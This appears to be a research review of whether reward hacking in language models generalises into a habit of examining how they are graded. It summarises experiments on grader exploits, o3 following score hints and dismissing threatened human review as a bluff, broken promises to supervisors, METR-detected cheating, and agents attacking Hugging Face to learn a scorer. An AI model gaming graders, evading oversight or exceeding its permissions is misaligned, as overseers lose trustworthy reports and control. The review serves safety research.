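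Yudelson and Ivanov had shared the intuition that a model generalises more when it can't memorise its exploits and has to reason about each one. After seeing their results, they raised the opposite possibility. A model that uses the same two or three exploits everywhere might come to think of itself as a reward hacker, which could affect its behaviour in unrelated situations. A model that uses many exploits might instead learn which one works in each setting, without forming a general idea of itself as a reward hacker. If so, variety would protect against emergent misalignment.

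They give this as one of several hypotheses and point out its weaknesses. They thought of it after seeing the results, and it is hard to distinguish from too little training. They also don't think their environments were more varied than Anthropic's, so variety can't easily explain why their models behaved better than Anthropic's reportedly did. They suspect that documents or prompts about reward hacking may matter more, because these could lead a model to treat all its exploits as examples of one trait before it has learned any of them.

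The UK results give another reason for doubt. GPT-OSS 120B, the only model both teams trained, showed little or no broader misconduct whether it had learned three exploits from a prompt or found many by itself. The two studies' results may therefore differ more because of the Olmo models than because of the number of exploits. GPT-OSS and Kimi do become misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code, but learning by imitation may affect them differently from reinforcement learning.

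An identity also differs from a habit of looking for flaws. A model could check every grader for weaknesses without thinking of itself as a cheat, and a model with a strong "reward hacker" identity could try its three usual exploits on each new task and then give up. The guess about identity concerns how far misconduct spreads into other areas. The maze and the number-guessing task test searching more directly, and in those tests the varied training had produced little searching.

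Real training may involve less variety than these experiments, too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studied models trained on medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a rubric. Exploitation grew during training and was concentrated in a few recurring errors by the checker. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. A model can exploit those three errors on thousands of questions with little searching, because the checker is lenient in the same ways each time.

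## What carries over: willingness, skill, searching or interest in the score?

A model can cheat more often on unfamiliar tasks without ever having examined a grader. It may have become less reluctant to cheat, or better at it, and other changes would produce the same rise. To tell them apart, it helps to split a deliberate exploit into three steps:

P(hack) = P(look) × P(find | look) × P(use | find)

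P(look) is the chance that the model examines how the scoring works. P(find | look) is the chance that, if it looks, it works out an exploit it can carry out, and P(use | find) is the chance that it then uses the exploit. Six explanations differ in which of these probabilities training changes, or in why it changes.

| What training changed | Where cheating should rise | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
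| Reluctance: the model holds back less | Wherever a flaw is plain to see | Little change when a user asks for exploits, since reluctance matters less there |
| Technique: the model carries out exploits better | On request as much as unasked | No change in how often it tries |
| Searching: the model routinely examines graders | Where the flaw is hidden | It examines sound graders too |
| Belief: the model expects graders to have flaws | Where the flaw is hidden and looking is cheap | It looks less once it has good reason to trust the grader |
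| Aim: the model pursues the score itself | Wherever cheating is the surest route to a high score | It also adopts harmless preferences of the grader |
| Reading of the request: the model takes the user to want exploits | Where the instructions leave room for that reading | It stops when the user credibly rules exploits out |

Suppose that, before training, a model looks for grader errors in 10% of attempts, finds a workable exploit in half of those cases, and then uses it one time in five. It cheats in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%, of attempts. If training only removes its reluctance to use exploits, the rate rises to 5%. If training only makes it look in half of its attempts, the rate also rises to 5%. If training only makes it better at finding exploits when it looks, the rate rises to at most 2%.

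If the prompt states the flaw, the model doesn't have to search for it. A model that cheats in 10% of such attempts before training might cheat in 50% after losing its reluctance, but it would stay at 10% if it had only learned to search. Most of the fine-tuning experiments stated the flaw or hinted at it, so they could detect a change in willingness or technique but hardly any change in searching. EleutherAI's runs with and without a request for exploits separated two of the explanations. Qwen 3 32B improved mostly when asked for exploits, as better technique predicts.

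### From accidental to deliberate exploits

In later work on the djinn dataset, EleutherAI tried to detect reward hacking before it became common. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on the dataset's exploits, saved copies during training, and had the early copies attempt each test problem 64 times. The share of attempts that exploited the grader rose from about 0.03% in the first copy to 61% in the last. EleutherAI then searched the model's written reasoning in successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

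| Saved copy | Exploits examined | No such word in the reasoning | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3 (75%) | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 35 (62.5%) | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 32 (16.7%) | 41% |

EleutherAI says the early exploits look accidental and the later ones look deliberate. An accidental exploit fits none of the six explanations, because the model neither looked for a flaw nor chose to use one. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accidental exploits would strengthen the ordinary reasoning that produced them, not a habit of examining graders. It could strengthen that habit only once exploits involved reasoning about the grader. In this experiment, however, the model learned by imitating exploits, so the results don't show that reward would turn accidental exploits into deliberate ones.

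A word search is also a crude test of intent, because a model might note that its function receives the expected output as an extra argument and decide to return it without using any word on the list. Four exploits are too few for a meaningful percentage, since the true share behind "three of four" could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%. The fall from 35 of 56 to 32 of 192 is more convincing, unless a few problems account for most of the exploits. The table gives no evidence about whether models search for flaws, because every problem contained a hint about its flaw.

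EleutherAI's write-up also describes the training data in two incompatible ways. One description says the model trained on 674 problems covering 14 exploit types, none of which were among the test types. The other says it trained on "the test split (611 problems)", which would mean it practised the same exploits that EleutherAI then tested. The stated training length fits 611 problems better than 674, so the second number isn't a simple misprint. But the training steps listed with it don't match those in the results, so the second description may refer to a separate model that EleutherAI did train on the test exploits. The shift from accidental to deliberate exploits appears either way, but it is evidence of transfer only if the training and test types differed.

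That separate model provided a useful test of reluctance and technique. EleutherAI fine-tuned it on exploit answers without reasoning. When it was then allowed to reason, it still exploited the grader in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally stated the intention to do so. Training on the answers alone had therefore changed the model's reasoning too.

EleutherAI next had the barely trained GPT-OSS continue from opening passages of this model's reasoning. GPT-OSS exploited the grader in 4.1% of attempts when given the first five words and 18.6% when given the first 100, compared with about 0.03% when given none. A 100-word passage can contain a whole plan, so the higher rate may partly reflect techniques GPT-OSS took from the text. Five words can hardly convey a technique, so the 4.1% rate suggests that GPT-OSS could already carry out some of the exploits but seldom considered them.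 However, EleutherAI used only passages that had led to successful exploits, and these probably came from the easier problems.

### Honest answers that still taught hacking

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a forum post, describes an experiment in which no exploit earned credit. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems, each with a few visible tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write a special case for the wrong test, which counted as a hack. The researchers first told the model, in a system prompt, to pass the tests even by special-casing, or it would not get its reward. With this prompt, it hacked 28% of the time.

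From ten attempts at each problem, the researchers kept only solutions without special cases. They removed two or three hacks that an automatic judge had missed, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest solutions and the reasoning that led to them, but replaced the encouraging prompt with a neutral one. On new problems of the same type, the model hacked significantly more often than before. A copy trained on the same solutions with the original prompt hacked less.

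The reasoning in the examples explains much of this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and identified one test as wrong in 20%. In one example it considered building a workaround for the wrong tests but then implemented the correct logic. Training on such examples under a neutral prompt teaches the model to bring up the tests without being told to.

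Honest answers could then raise the hacking rate. Suppose the model initially considers gaming the tests in 10% of attempts and games them in half of those, for a hacking rate of 5%. If the honest examples make it consider gaming in 40% of attempts but do it in only a quarter of those, the rate rises to 10%. If the model had initially considered gaming in 80% of attempts, the same examples could do little to raise that figure. They would mostly teach it to refrain, and the rate would fall from 40% to 20%.

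The results on other models follow this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked a lot from the start. In every model, hacking was higher after training with the neutral prompt than with the original one. The researchers took this as evidence against a purely subliminal effect, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through data with no visible connection to the trait, but said such an effect may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where hacking rose most.

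The researchers did not run a control that trained a model on the solutions without the reasoning. A commenter predicted that most of the rise would vanish in that control, and the researchers agreed that it would be a valuable test. They found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say the effect almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models hack today.

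So the model learned to focus on the tests from the researchers' original instruction, not from a rewarded flaw or from facts about graders. This complicates the earlier assumption that sound tasks weaken a habit of examining graders. If a model reasons about the tests on a sound task and then solves it honestly, the high score strengthens that reasoning too. The effect would be small when few successful attempts mention the grader, and larger in a model that already discusses its grader often.

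Another commenter argued that training on the written reasoning behind a correct answer clearly makes that reasoning more likely, but may not reinforce the hidden reasoning that produced it. Training favours the easiest way for the network to produce the same text, which may differ from the original process. A model that found an exploit by searching might therefore become more likely to use the exploit without becoming more likely to search, especially if training rewards only the final answer.

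### Reading about reward hacking

In the opposite kind of experiment, models received information about hacking but no examples of it. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, further trained several Anthropic models on invented documents. One set described a Claude that always hacks when it has the chance, and the other a Claude that never does. Both sets used reward-hacking terms about equally often, so vocabulary alone shouldn't explain differences between the resulting models.

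The researchers tested the models on tasks that lightly encouraged cheating, such as writing a positive review of a phone with known faults. The figures for their largest model and for Haiku, a smaller one, were:

| Model and documents | Hacked | Reasoned about getting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Largest, before the documents | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Largest, "always hacks" | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Largest, "never hacks" | 3.5% | 2.2% |
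| Haiku, before the documents | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Haiku, "always hacks" | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Haiku, "never hacks" | 2.9% | 0.3% |

After the "never hacks" documents, which presented following the user's intent as the most efficient way to earn reward, the largest model reasoned about reward more but hacked less. Aiming for a high score therefore leads to hacking only if the model also expects hacking to be a good way to get one, which is why the table of explanations lists the aim and the belief separately.

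Serious cheating remained very rare. After a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, Haiku tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09% of Python problems if it had read the "always hacks" documents, and in 0.02% if it had read neither set. More realistic training afterwards reduced overwriting to roughly zero and left only small effects on milder forms of hacking.

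These results come from knowledge the models gained from documents, since they had never been rewarded for an exploit. Alongside the claim that Anthropic's training environments are vulnerable, the "always hacks" documents claimed that Claude wants to maximise reward above all else and will always hack when it can. A model could respond by expecting flaws or by acting like the Claude in the documents. Separating the two would require documents that describe flawed graders without describing how any model behaves. Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and the effects didn't appear in every size of model.

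They also ran a small experiment in which exploiting the grader's flaws did earn reward. They took models that rarely reasoned about reward after ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers, and trained them with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. All the models hacked more, but those earlier trained on the "always hacks" documents also reasoned about reward far more often than the others. The documents still had an effect that was no longer visible in ordinary behaviour, and training with the flawed grader brought it out. Two models can thus receive identical training on flawed graders and hack similarly for different reasons.

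Models don't always act on beliefs they learn from documents. Golechha and colleagues' models could describe three exploits but hardly ever used them without encouragement. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on roughly 56,000 documents describing a world in which people had come to see reward hacking as useful for alignment, for example because Anthropic used hacking models to find faults in its reward specifications. This training did not protect the models from emergent misalignment after reward hacking. If beliefs learned from documents can be this shallow, a model's failure to act on one is weak evidence that the same belief would make no difference if the model had formed it through its own experience.

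### Rewarding 46 quirks and testing five others

The closest match to unrelated grader errors comes from work on hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit a long list of supposed reward-model quirks. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and published enough detail to show what the model had and hadn't learned.

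The quirks are deliberately odd and have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them higher. Examples are recipes that contain chocolate, answers about countries that put the population in brackets, numbers with needless decimal places, and health advice that never suggests seeing a doctor. The researchers first trained Llama on documents that described 52 such quirks as findings from a study. They held out five of the 51 quirks used in the next stage.

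In that stage they collected several answers to each question, some written with instructions to maximise the reward model's score. An answer earned one point for each quirk that applied to the question and appeared in the answer. They paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest, and trained Llama with direct preference optimisation, which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. They removed examples in which any of the five held-out quirks applied or appeared.

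Llama then exploited both the rewarded and the held-out quirks more often than it had after training on the documents alone. The test used 100 questions for each quirk, chosen so that applying the quirk would be plainly inappropriate. Rewarding 46 quirks had made the model act on five others that it had only read about, which learning each rewarded trick separately would not explain.

But Llama knew the held-out quirks from the documents, so it didn't have to look for anything. The result shows that reward can turn knowledge about graders into behaviour, but it is consistent with several of the explanations. Llama may have become more willing to apply any quirk it knew of, started aiming for a high score from the reward model, or concluded from the training that its trainers wanted quirks. Improved skill is an unlikely explanation, because adding chocolate to a recipe takes no skill.

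A further test used new preferences, so that Llama could not benefit from having read about them beforehand. The researchers gave Llama a set of news articles, one of which reported a preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and attributed it either to reward models or to another source, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. They then asked Llama about an unrelated article. A model that aims at reward should follow the preference more when it belongs to a reward model. Llama followed it only slightly more, and the margins of error largely overlapped. In the original Haiku model, the gap between reward models and other sources grew by 11 percentage points over training, so the results for the two models differ on how far the aim of getting reward had spread.

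The training method also mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it used the trained quirks more than it had after training on the documents alone, but the held-out quirks less. They suspect that their filter let through answers that could have included a held-out quirk but didn't, so imitation taught Llama to leave it out. The paired method would not teach this, because it learns from the difference between two answers and neither would contain the quirk. Imitation experiments may understate transfer if their examples include answers like these.

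In the replication, the researchers also looked for what the quirks might share inside the network, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They found one feature that became active when Llama added a population, a needless decimal, a film recommendation or a plea to vote, and that also responded to the training documents. This would fit the shared direction u in the additive model, where one internal change produces many unrelated tricks. However, the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers picked it from the 20 most active ones. They did not test whether switching it off stopped the exploitation.

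### Several aims behind one behaviour

Even clear evidence that a model aims at the score would leave open what exactly it wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several aims that all do well in training. A model might want a high score on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. It might instead want the highest return on each individual action, or to remain the model that its developers deploy.

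The return on an action at step t is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Developers usually give a language model a single reward R at the end of an episode. Without discounting (γ = 1), every action then has the same return, R, so a model that pursues return behaves exactly like one that pursues the episode's score. In training, a model that aims to be deployed will also try to score well, as will a scheming model, which aims to be selected for the sake of some later goal. A "kludge", a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour, may do the same. A toolkit of exploits would be part of such a patchwork.

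The essay also describes a model that still considers itself a helpful assistant but was convinced by training that users want whatever the grader rewards. This case resembles the reading of the request. The model would cheat like a reward-seeker but might stop if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else.

The essay proposes an "honest test" to tell some of these aims apart. Developers would truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about current reward would take the offer, even if it expected its developers to retrain it afterwards. A model that wants to be deployed would decline, to avoid being discovered. The test's weakness is that a model may not believe the offer, particularly if developers have trained it against earlier tests of this kind.

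Højmark and colleagues test whether a model aims for the score, using a method that doesn't depend on the model's trust. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents about coding style. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set describes how any model behaves, so the copies can't be imitating a character. If the first copy writes many more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader over the user.

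The researchers had to give the two parties opposing preferences. In early trials they changed only one party's preference, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that documents attributed to European law, because it reasoned that the leadership must support the law. Similarly, a helpful model might adopt a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

The researchers applied the test to versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tasks. Averaged over comparisons with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS to 86 in the version trained to hack. For Kimi, it rose from 2 points to 15.

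Most of the other explanations have trouble with this result. Choosing a loop or a comprehension isn't cheating, so reluctance to cheat shouldn't matter, and both models have the skill to write either. The documents supplied the preference, so there was nothing to search for. In the comparison with users, a model that only wanted to please users had a stated reason to choose the other style. The authors conclude that the hacking models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, since the documents never mentioned the exploits from training.

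As in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, the trained models are compared with the original models, not with copies trained on sound tasks. Long training of any kind might make a model more responsive to graders, as the rise during OpenAI's o3 run suggests. The style test also used documents about an OpenAI grader for both models, which may have been less relevant to Kimi.

Redwood's models had learned to get past their tasks mainly by editing the unit test files, which is much less varied than a mix of padding, flattery, copied outputs and invented citations. If practice at this one family of exploits can raise the gap from 33 to 86 points, models may not need varied, unrelated errors to develop an aim at the score. Nobody has measured whether the same models also develop a habit of searching for grader errors.

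### Measuring the search itself

A test for searching has to record what a model does before it cheats, including on tasks where there is nothing to exploit. An experimenter could give a model unfamiliar tasks with graders that it can inspect by taking a few extra steps. Half of the graders would have a flaw, and nothing outside a grader would show whether it had one. The prompt would describe the task fully without mentioning flaws.

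The main measurement would be the share of attempts in which the model examines the scoring of a sound task, and the number of steps it spends doing so. P(find | look) is zero on such a task, so better technique or lower reluctance can't produce a successful exploit that might be mistaken for evidence of searching. Measuring inspection would also take less data. Suppose training doubles P(look) from 10% to 20% in the earlier example, which raises successful hacking on flawed tasks from 1% to 2%. With the usual statistical thresholds, detecting the change in inspection would take about 200 independent attempts per model, while detecting the change in hacking would take about 2,300.

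The test would need at least three versions of the model. One would train by reinforcement learning on tasks whose graders have many unrelated flaws, another on the same tasks with the graders repaired, and a third on an equal number of tasks whose graders all share one flaw. If only training on varied flaws increased inspection, variety would be the likely cause. If training on repaired graders increased it just as much, the cause would be long practice on tasks with graders, or the attention to tests that the perfect-labels experiment produced.

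Inspection can also be innocent, because a good coding model, like a human programmer, reads the tests to learn what the code should do. The experimenter would therefore count actions that help only with cheating, such as checking whether the score file can be overwritten, separately from reading the tests. Some attempts could also include a complete and credible statement of how the scoring works, which should reduce inspection by a reward-seeking model more than by a flaw-seeking one. A credible report that others had audited the grader and found no flaws would test whether inspection depends on expecting flaws, because a model that looks only when it expects them should look less.

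*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends that reports on reward hacking state whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. Closing the loophole would be a useful second stage here, because a model with a searching habit would go back to the grader to look for another error, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov's models often stopped after one exploit.

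Searching is easiest to measure in coding tasks, where a record of commands shows which files the model opened. An essay or a quiz has no scoring file, so the experimenter could instead allow several trial submissions and count how often the model changes only one feature, such as length, to see how the score responds. That would extend the test to the kinds of task where a habit learned from unrelated errors would have to work.

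## Do frontier models look for how they are graded?

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, have trained on far more graders than any experimenter could build, and many of those graders presumably had flaws. If varied flaws teach a general habit of examining graders, these models should have it. The most detailed evidence again comes from the copies of o3 that OpenAI saved during its capability training.

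### A number and a hint

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes the simplest test. The prompt asks the model for one kind of number, but stray grading information implies that an odd number will earn the reward. The gaming rate is the share of answers that follow this hint. The late copy of o3 had a higher gaming rate than the early copy under every wording of the instruction tested, although the wording greatly affected the rate. The late copy also had a higher rate than the released o3, which had been through safety training.

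o3 seemed to be reasoning about the grader, although the researchers had first assumed it was trying to work out whether a scenario was real or a test. It often correctly identified a test of its alignment, reasoned at length, and then chose the misaligned action anyway. When a prompt asks for a number, the question of whether the situation is real doesn't arise.

The model didn't follow the hint when the researchers labelled the field "cost", "loss" or "evaluation", but with labels such as "score" or "grade" it followed the hint more and more as training went on. "Evaluation" fits this pattern less neatly, since a high evaluation is normally good, though the researchers group it with the negative labels. The difference between labels is evidence against the explanation that the model used the hint simply because it was conspicuous, which is the Chekhov's gun problem that the GPT-4.1 researchers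 raised about their own tasks. A model that used any conspicuous hint would have followed it under every label. In another version, the late copy followed a hint written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, after decoding it by reasoning alone.

Warnings helped only partly. The late copy still sometimes followed the hint after the researchers told it that doing so would be misaligned, and after increasingly emphatic instructions not to. They then told it what percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The model was somewhat sensitive to the percentage, but it sometimes followed the hint even when it was almost certain to be caught. It also sometimes did so when told that a human would read its reasoning after any violation. In those cases the model often concluded that the threat was a bluff, writing in one passage that "there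 is no actual human review".

Like the fine-tuning tests that stated the flaw, this test mostly measures whether the model uses a flaw, although the Brainfuck version takes some effort to understand the hint. The researchers also warn against reading too much into any single answer, because two parts of the prompt conflict and the model considers nearly every interpretation. The test shows which interpretation the model leans towards and how that changes during training.

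### More thought about graders, few successful hacks

In a March 2026 report, OpenAI defined metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's narrative. An automated monitor of the models' written reasoning found more metagaming as o3's capability training went on, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. Remarks that a scenario looked like an alignment test, a narrower category, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests, although this stretch of training included no alignment tasks, and stayed at zero in the engineering tasks. So the increase common to both settings was in reasoning about how the work would be judged.

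The increase in metagaming doesn't seem to come from longer reasoning. In a test that pressures the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. When shown transcripts and asked which came from evaluations, the model did not become significantly more accurate over the same period. OpenAI suggests that the model's propensity may have changed more than its ability, which in the three-step account would mean a higher P(look).

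The model's actions also changed, with later copies more often searching their surroundings for a grader they assumed was there. Yudelson and Ivanov's models seldom did this in the maze, even after training on a wide range of exploits. Højmark and colleagues found that both early and late copies of o3 opened grading scripts or ran searches aimed at the grader in up to a third of samples on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. In one transcript, the model came across a hidden grading file that checked for a certain piece of code, and it added that code to its program although the code had nothing to do with the task. The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how common such cases are.

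Even so, o3 did not reason about graders in every setting. In one question-answering test, reasoning about being evaluated rose during training when the prompt warned that a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, but not when a score below the threshold would block it. The researchers also said in later discussion that very simple coding tasks prompted almost no reasoning about oversight. This is roughly what the cost-and-gain model predicts for a habit that training rewards only where cues suggest it will help.

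OpenAI reports that the rate of successful reward hacking it observed remained very low across all the training environments in this period. This is evidence against the idea that models learned to look for grader flaws by being rewarded for exploiting them, since few exploits could have earned the reward that would strengthen the habit.

Even a very low rate of successful hacks could mean many exploits. At a rate of 0.1%, a training run that scored ten million attempts would have rewarded 10,000 hacks. OpenAI could also count only the hacks it noticed, and the flaws most useful to a model are the ones its developers miss. But a simpler explanation is that honest successes can also strengthen reasoning about tests, as in the perfect-labels experiment, even when the grader has no flaws. OpenAI suggests that metagaming may be broadly useful for earning high reward, and that heavy reinforcement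 learning of capable models might therefore select for it.

### Promises kept for the grader

Højmark and colleagues also used their documents about invented preferences to test honesty. They made o3 promise a supervisor not to use a restricted file-editing tool, then gave it a coding task that it could finish only by using that tool. One version of the model had trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version had trained on documents that swapped these preferences.

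| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in capability training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in capability training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. In the early copy, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below the original rate, probably because reading about honesty makes it more salient to any model. The comparison between the two sets therefore matters more than either figure alone.

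The late copy's honesty thus depended heavily on what it predicted would be rewarded. On the coding-style tests, Højmark and colleagues also set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against one another in pairs. The gaps between these authorities stayed fairly flat throughout training, while the gaps involving the grader grew. A general increase in deference to whatever the documents described would have widened all the gaps. The grader gaps grew clearly on short programming problems and on the promise task, but the growth was weaker and less certain on realistic multi-step coding and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

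As in the coding-style tests, the model had nothing to search for. The closest thing to evidence about flaws comes from Anthropic's system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that it publishes with its models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal activity represents more and less hackable environments differently, and that the difference grows during training. When Anthropic artificially weakened the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it.

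A model that tracks whether a grader can be exploited knows more than a list of tricks. But noticing a weakness is different from searching for one, and the signal could partly track other features that hackable environments share, such as looser instructions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's results as evidence of grader awareness rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking.

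### Cheating that changes the measurement

Outside evaluators have seen similar behaviour in later models. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tests models on software tasks and estimates a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. METR counts as cheating any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

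| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. When it discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the cheating evidently affected the harder tasks. The cost-and-gain model predicts the most cheating there, but an AI model that gave up on hard tasks and tried anything would behave the same way.

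In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by using its intermediate submissions to find out about a hidden set of tests, an attempt to learn in advance how it would be graded. METR gives no figure for how often the model cheated this way, and notes that prompts and exact task wording can affect cheating rates. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

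A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in a METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that this was the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack, and that they wanted to use this knowledge to trick the scorer or tamper with it. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks.

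This is the clearest known case of models working hard to learn how they would be scored, but it is limited evidence of a general habit. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, so honest work could not score at all. The agents also exchanged messages, so the hundreds of participants did not make hundreds of independent decisions. The investigators could not query the main model, which was internal, so they couldn't test how it behaved on a benchmark with solvable tasks. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

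### Does any of this mean that reward is the aim?

Alex Turner, whose work Højmark and colleagues cite, argued in 2022 that a model can consistently earn high reward without having any concept of reward. Some people thought reward hacking by newer models had proved him wrong, and he replied in December 2025 that people use "reward hacking" for two different things. One is finding unintended solutions, such as a program that hardcodes the expected answers. The other is aiming at reward, which means choosing actions because they raise the reward signal, such as searching for whatever input gets the highest score from a particular reward model, or altering the signal itself. He thinks the first is common and accounts for almost all the observed cases, and he sees little sign of the second.

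He also argued that written reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because a model that writes that a step will earn a higher reward might want the reward, or might treat the reward as a sign that it has done the job. He cited the experiment by Denison and colleagues as evidence for his view, because even a model that had practised a series of increasingly blatant exploits almost never rewrote its own reward.

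Turner has partly changed his view since 2022, when he assumed that a system would form its goals before it knew what reward was. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did then, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a model that mainly pursues reward.

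One reply accepted much of this. The commenter doubted that o3 would seize control of its reward if it could, but thought that it does want, in some weak sense, to "solve the task". In the commenter's view, what o3 treats as the task is closer to what the grader rewards than to what people intended, since it seems to include tampering with test code. On this view, o3 is a partial, context-dependent reward-seeker, and the trend matters more than the present state. Another commenter questioned the distinction, citing a model that was told to make a function run quickly and overwrote the timer so that it read zero. The timer could be part of the reward or an input to it, like a camera pointed at the work. A third commenter preferred to call it an input, but agreed that there are probably borderline cases.

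The later evidence weakens Turner's position somewhat. In the number test, the user's instruction is the specification, and the late copy of o3 broke it to satisfy a field labelled "score". That is harder to describe as an unintended way of meeting the specification, unless the model took the field to be part of it. Højmark and colleagues' results are less open to that reading, because their prompts did not mention the grader's preference. But a model gives up nothing by changing its quotation marks, and it can satisfy its grader as a means to something else. Their definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes models that do this and models that satisfy the grader for its own sake. METR's progress report of June 2026 is some evidence for a milder reading. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to have done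 so, but METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

People who have studied o3 closely also disagree about its aim. In the discussion of the number test, one commenter argued that only a model seeking reward on the current task would follow such an obvious hint, because a model with longer-term plans would avoid exposing itself. One of the researchers replied that o3 had never been trained to seem well-behaved at that point, so it had not learned to avoid exposure. The model also often reasoned that nobody would catch it, or that the developers secretly wanted to see cunning. The researcher concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

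A model that only wants its work to count as finished has as much reason to study the checker as one that wants the score. Turner's objection therefore applies to inferring reward-seeking from hacking, and largely doesn't affect whether models could have a habit of examining graders. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) proposes watching for models that hack in novel ways, since this would suggest that they were actively looking for every way to score well. It describes the misconduct of current models as "still somewhat incoherent".

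### No twin trained on flawless graders

We would need a second o3 or GPT-5.6 Sol, trained on the same tasks for just as long but with every grader repaired, to show that flawed graders caused any of this behaviour. Nobody outside the companies has such a model, and no company has reported training one. The saved copies of o3 offer the closest comparison, but training and ability increased together in that run.

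The missing comparison matters because the rival explanations predict nearly the same observations. Suppose it seems equally likely at first that o3 learned to examine graders because training rewarded it for exploiting flaws, or because it had long practice on graders of any quality. If the first explanation would produce a model like the late copy 80% of the time and the second 60% of the time, seeing the late copy raises the probability of the first from 50% to only 57%. Knowing how many exploits training rewarded, and of what kinds, would be much more informative, but the only public information about o3's training is that the rate of rewarded exploits was very low.

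Watching released models is less informative still, because safety training comes in between. OpenAI compared metagaming at the end of o3's capability training with metagaming in the released model, and three tests moved in different directions:

| Test | End of capability training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
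| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% |

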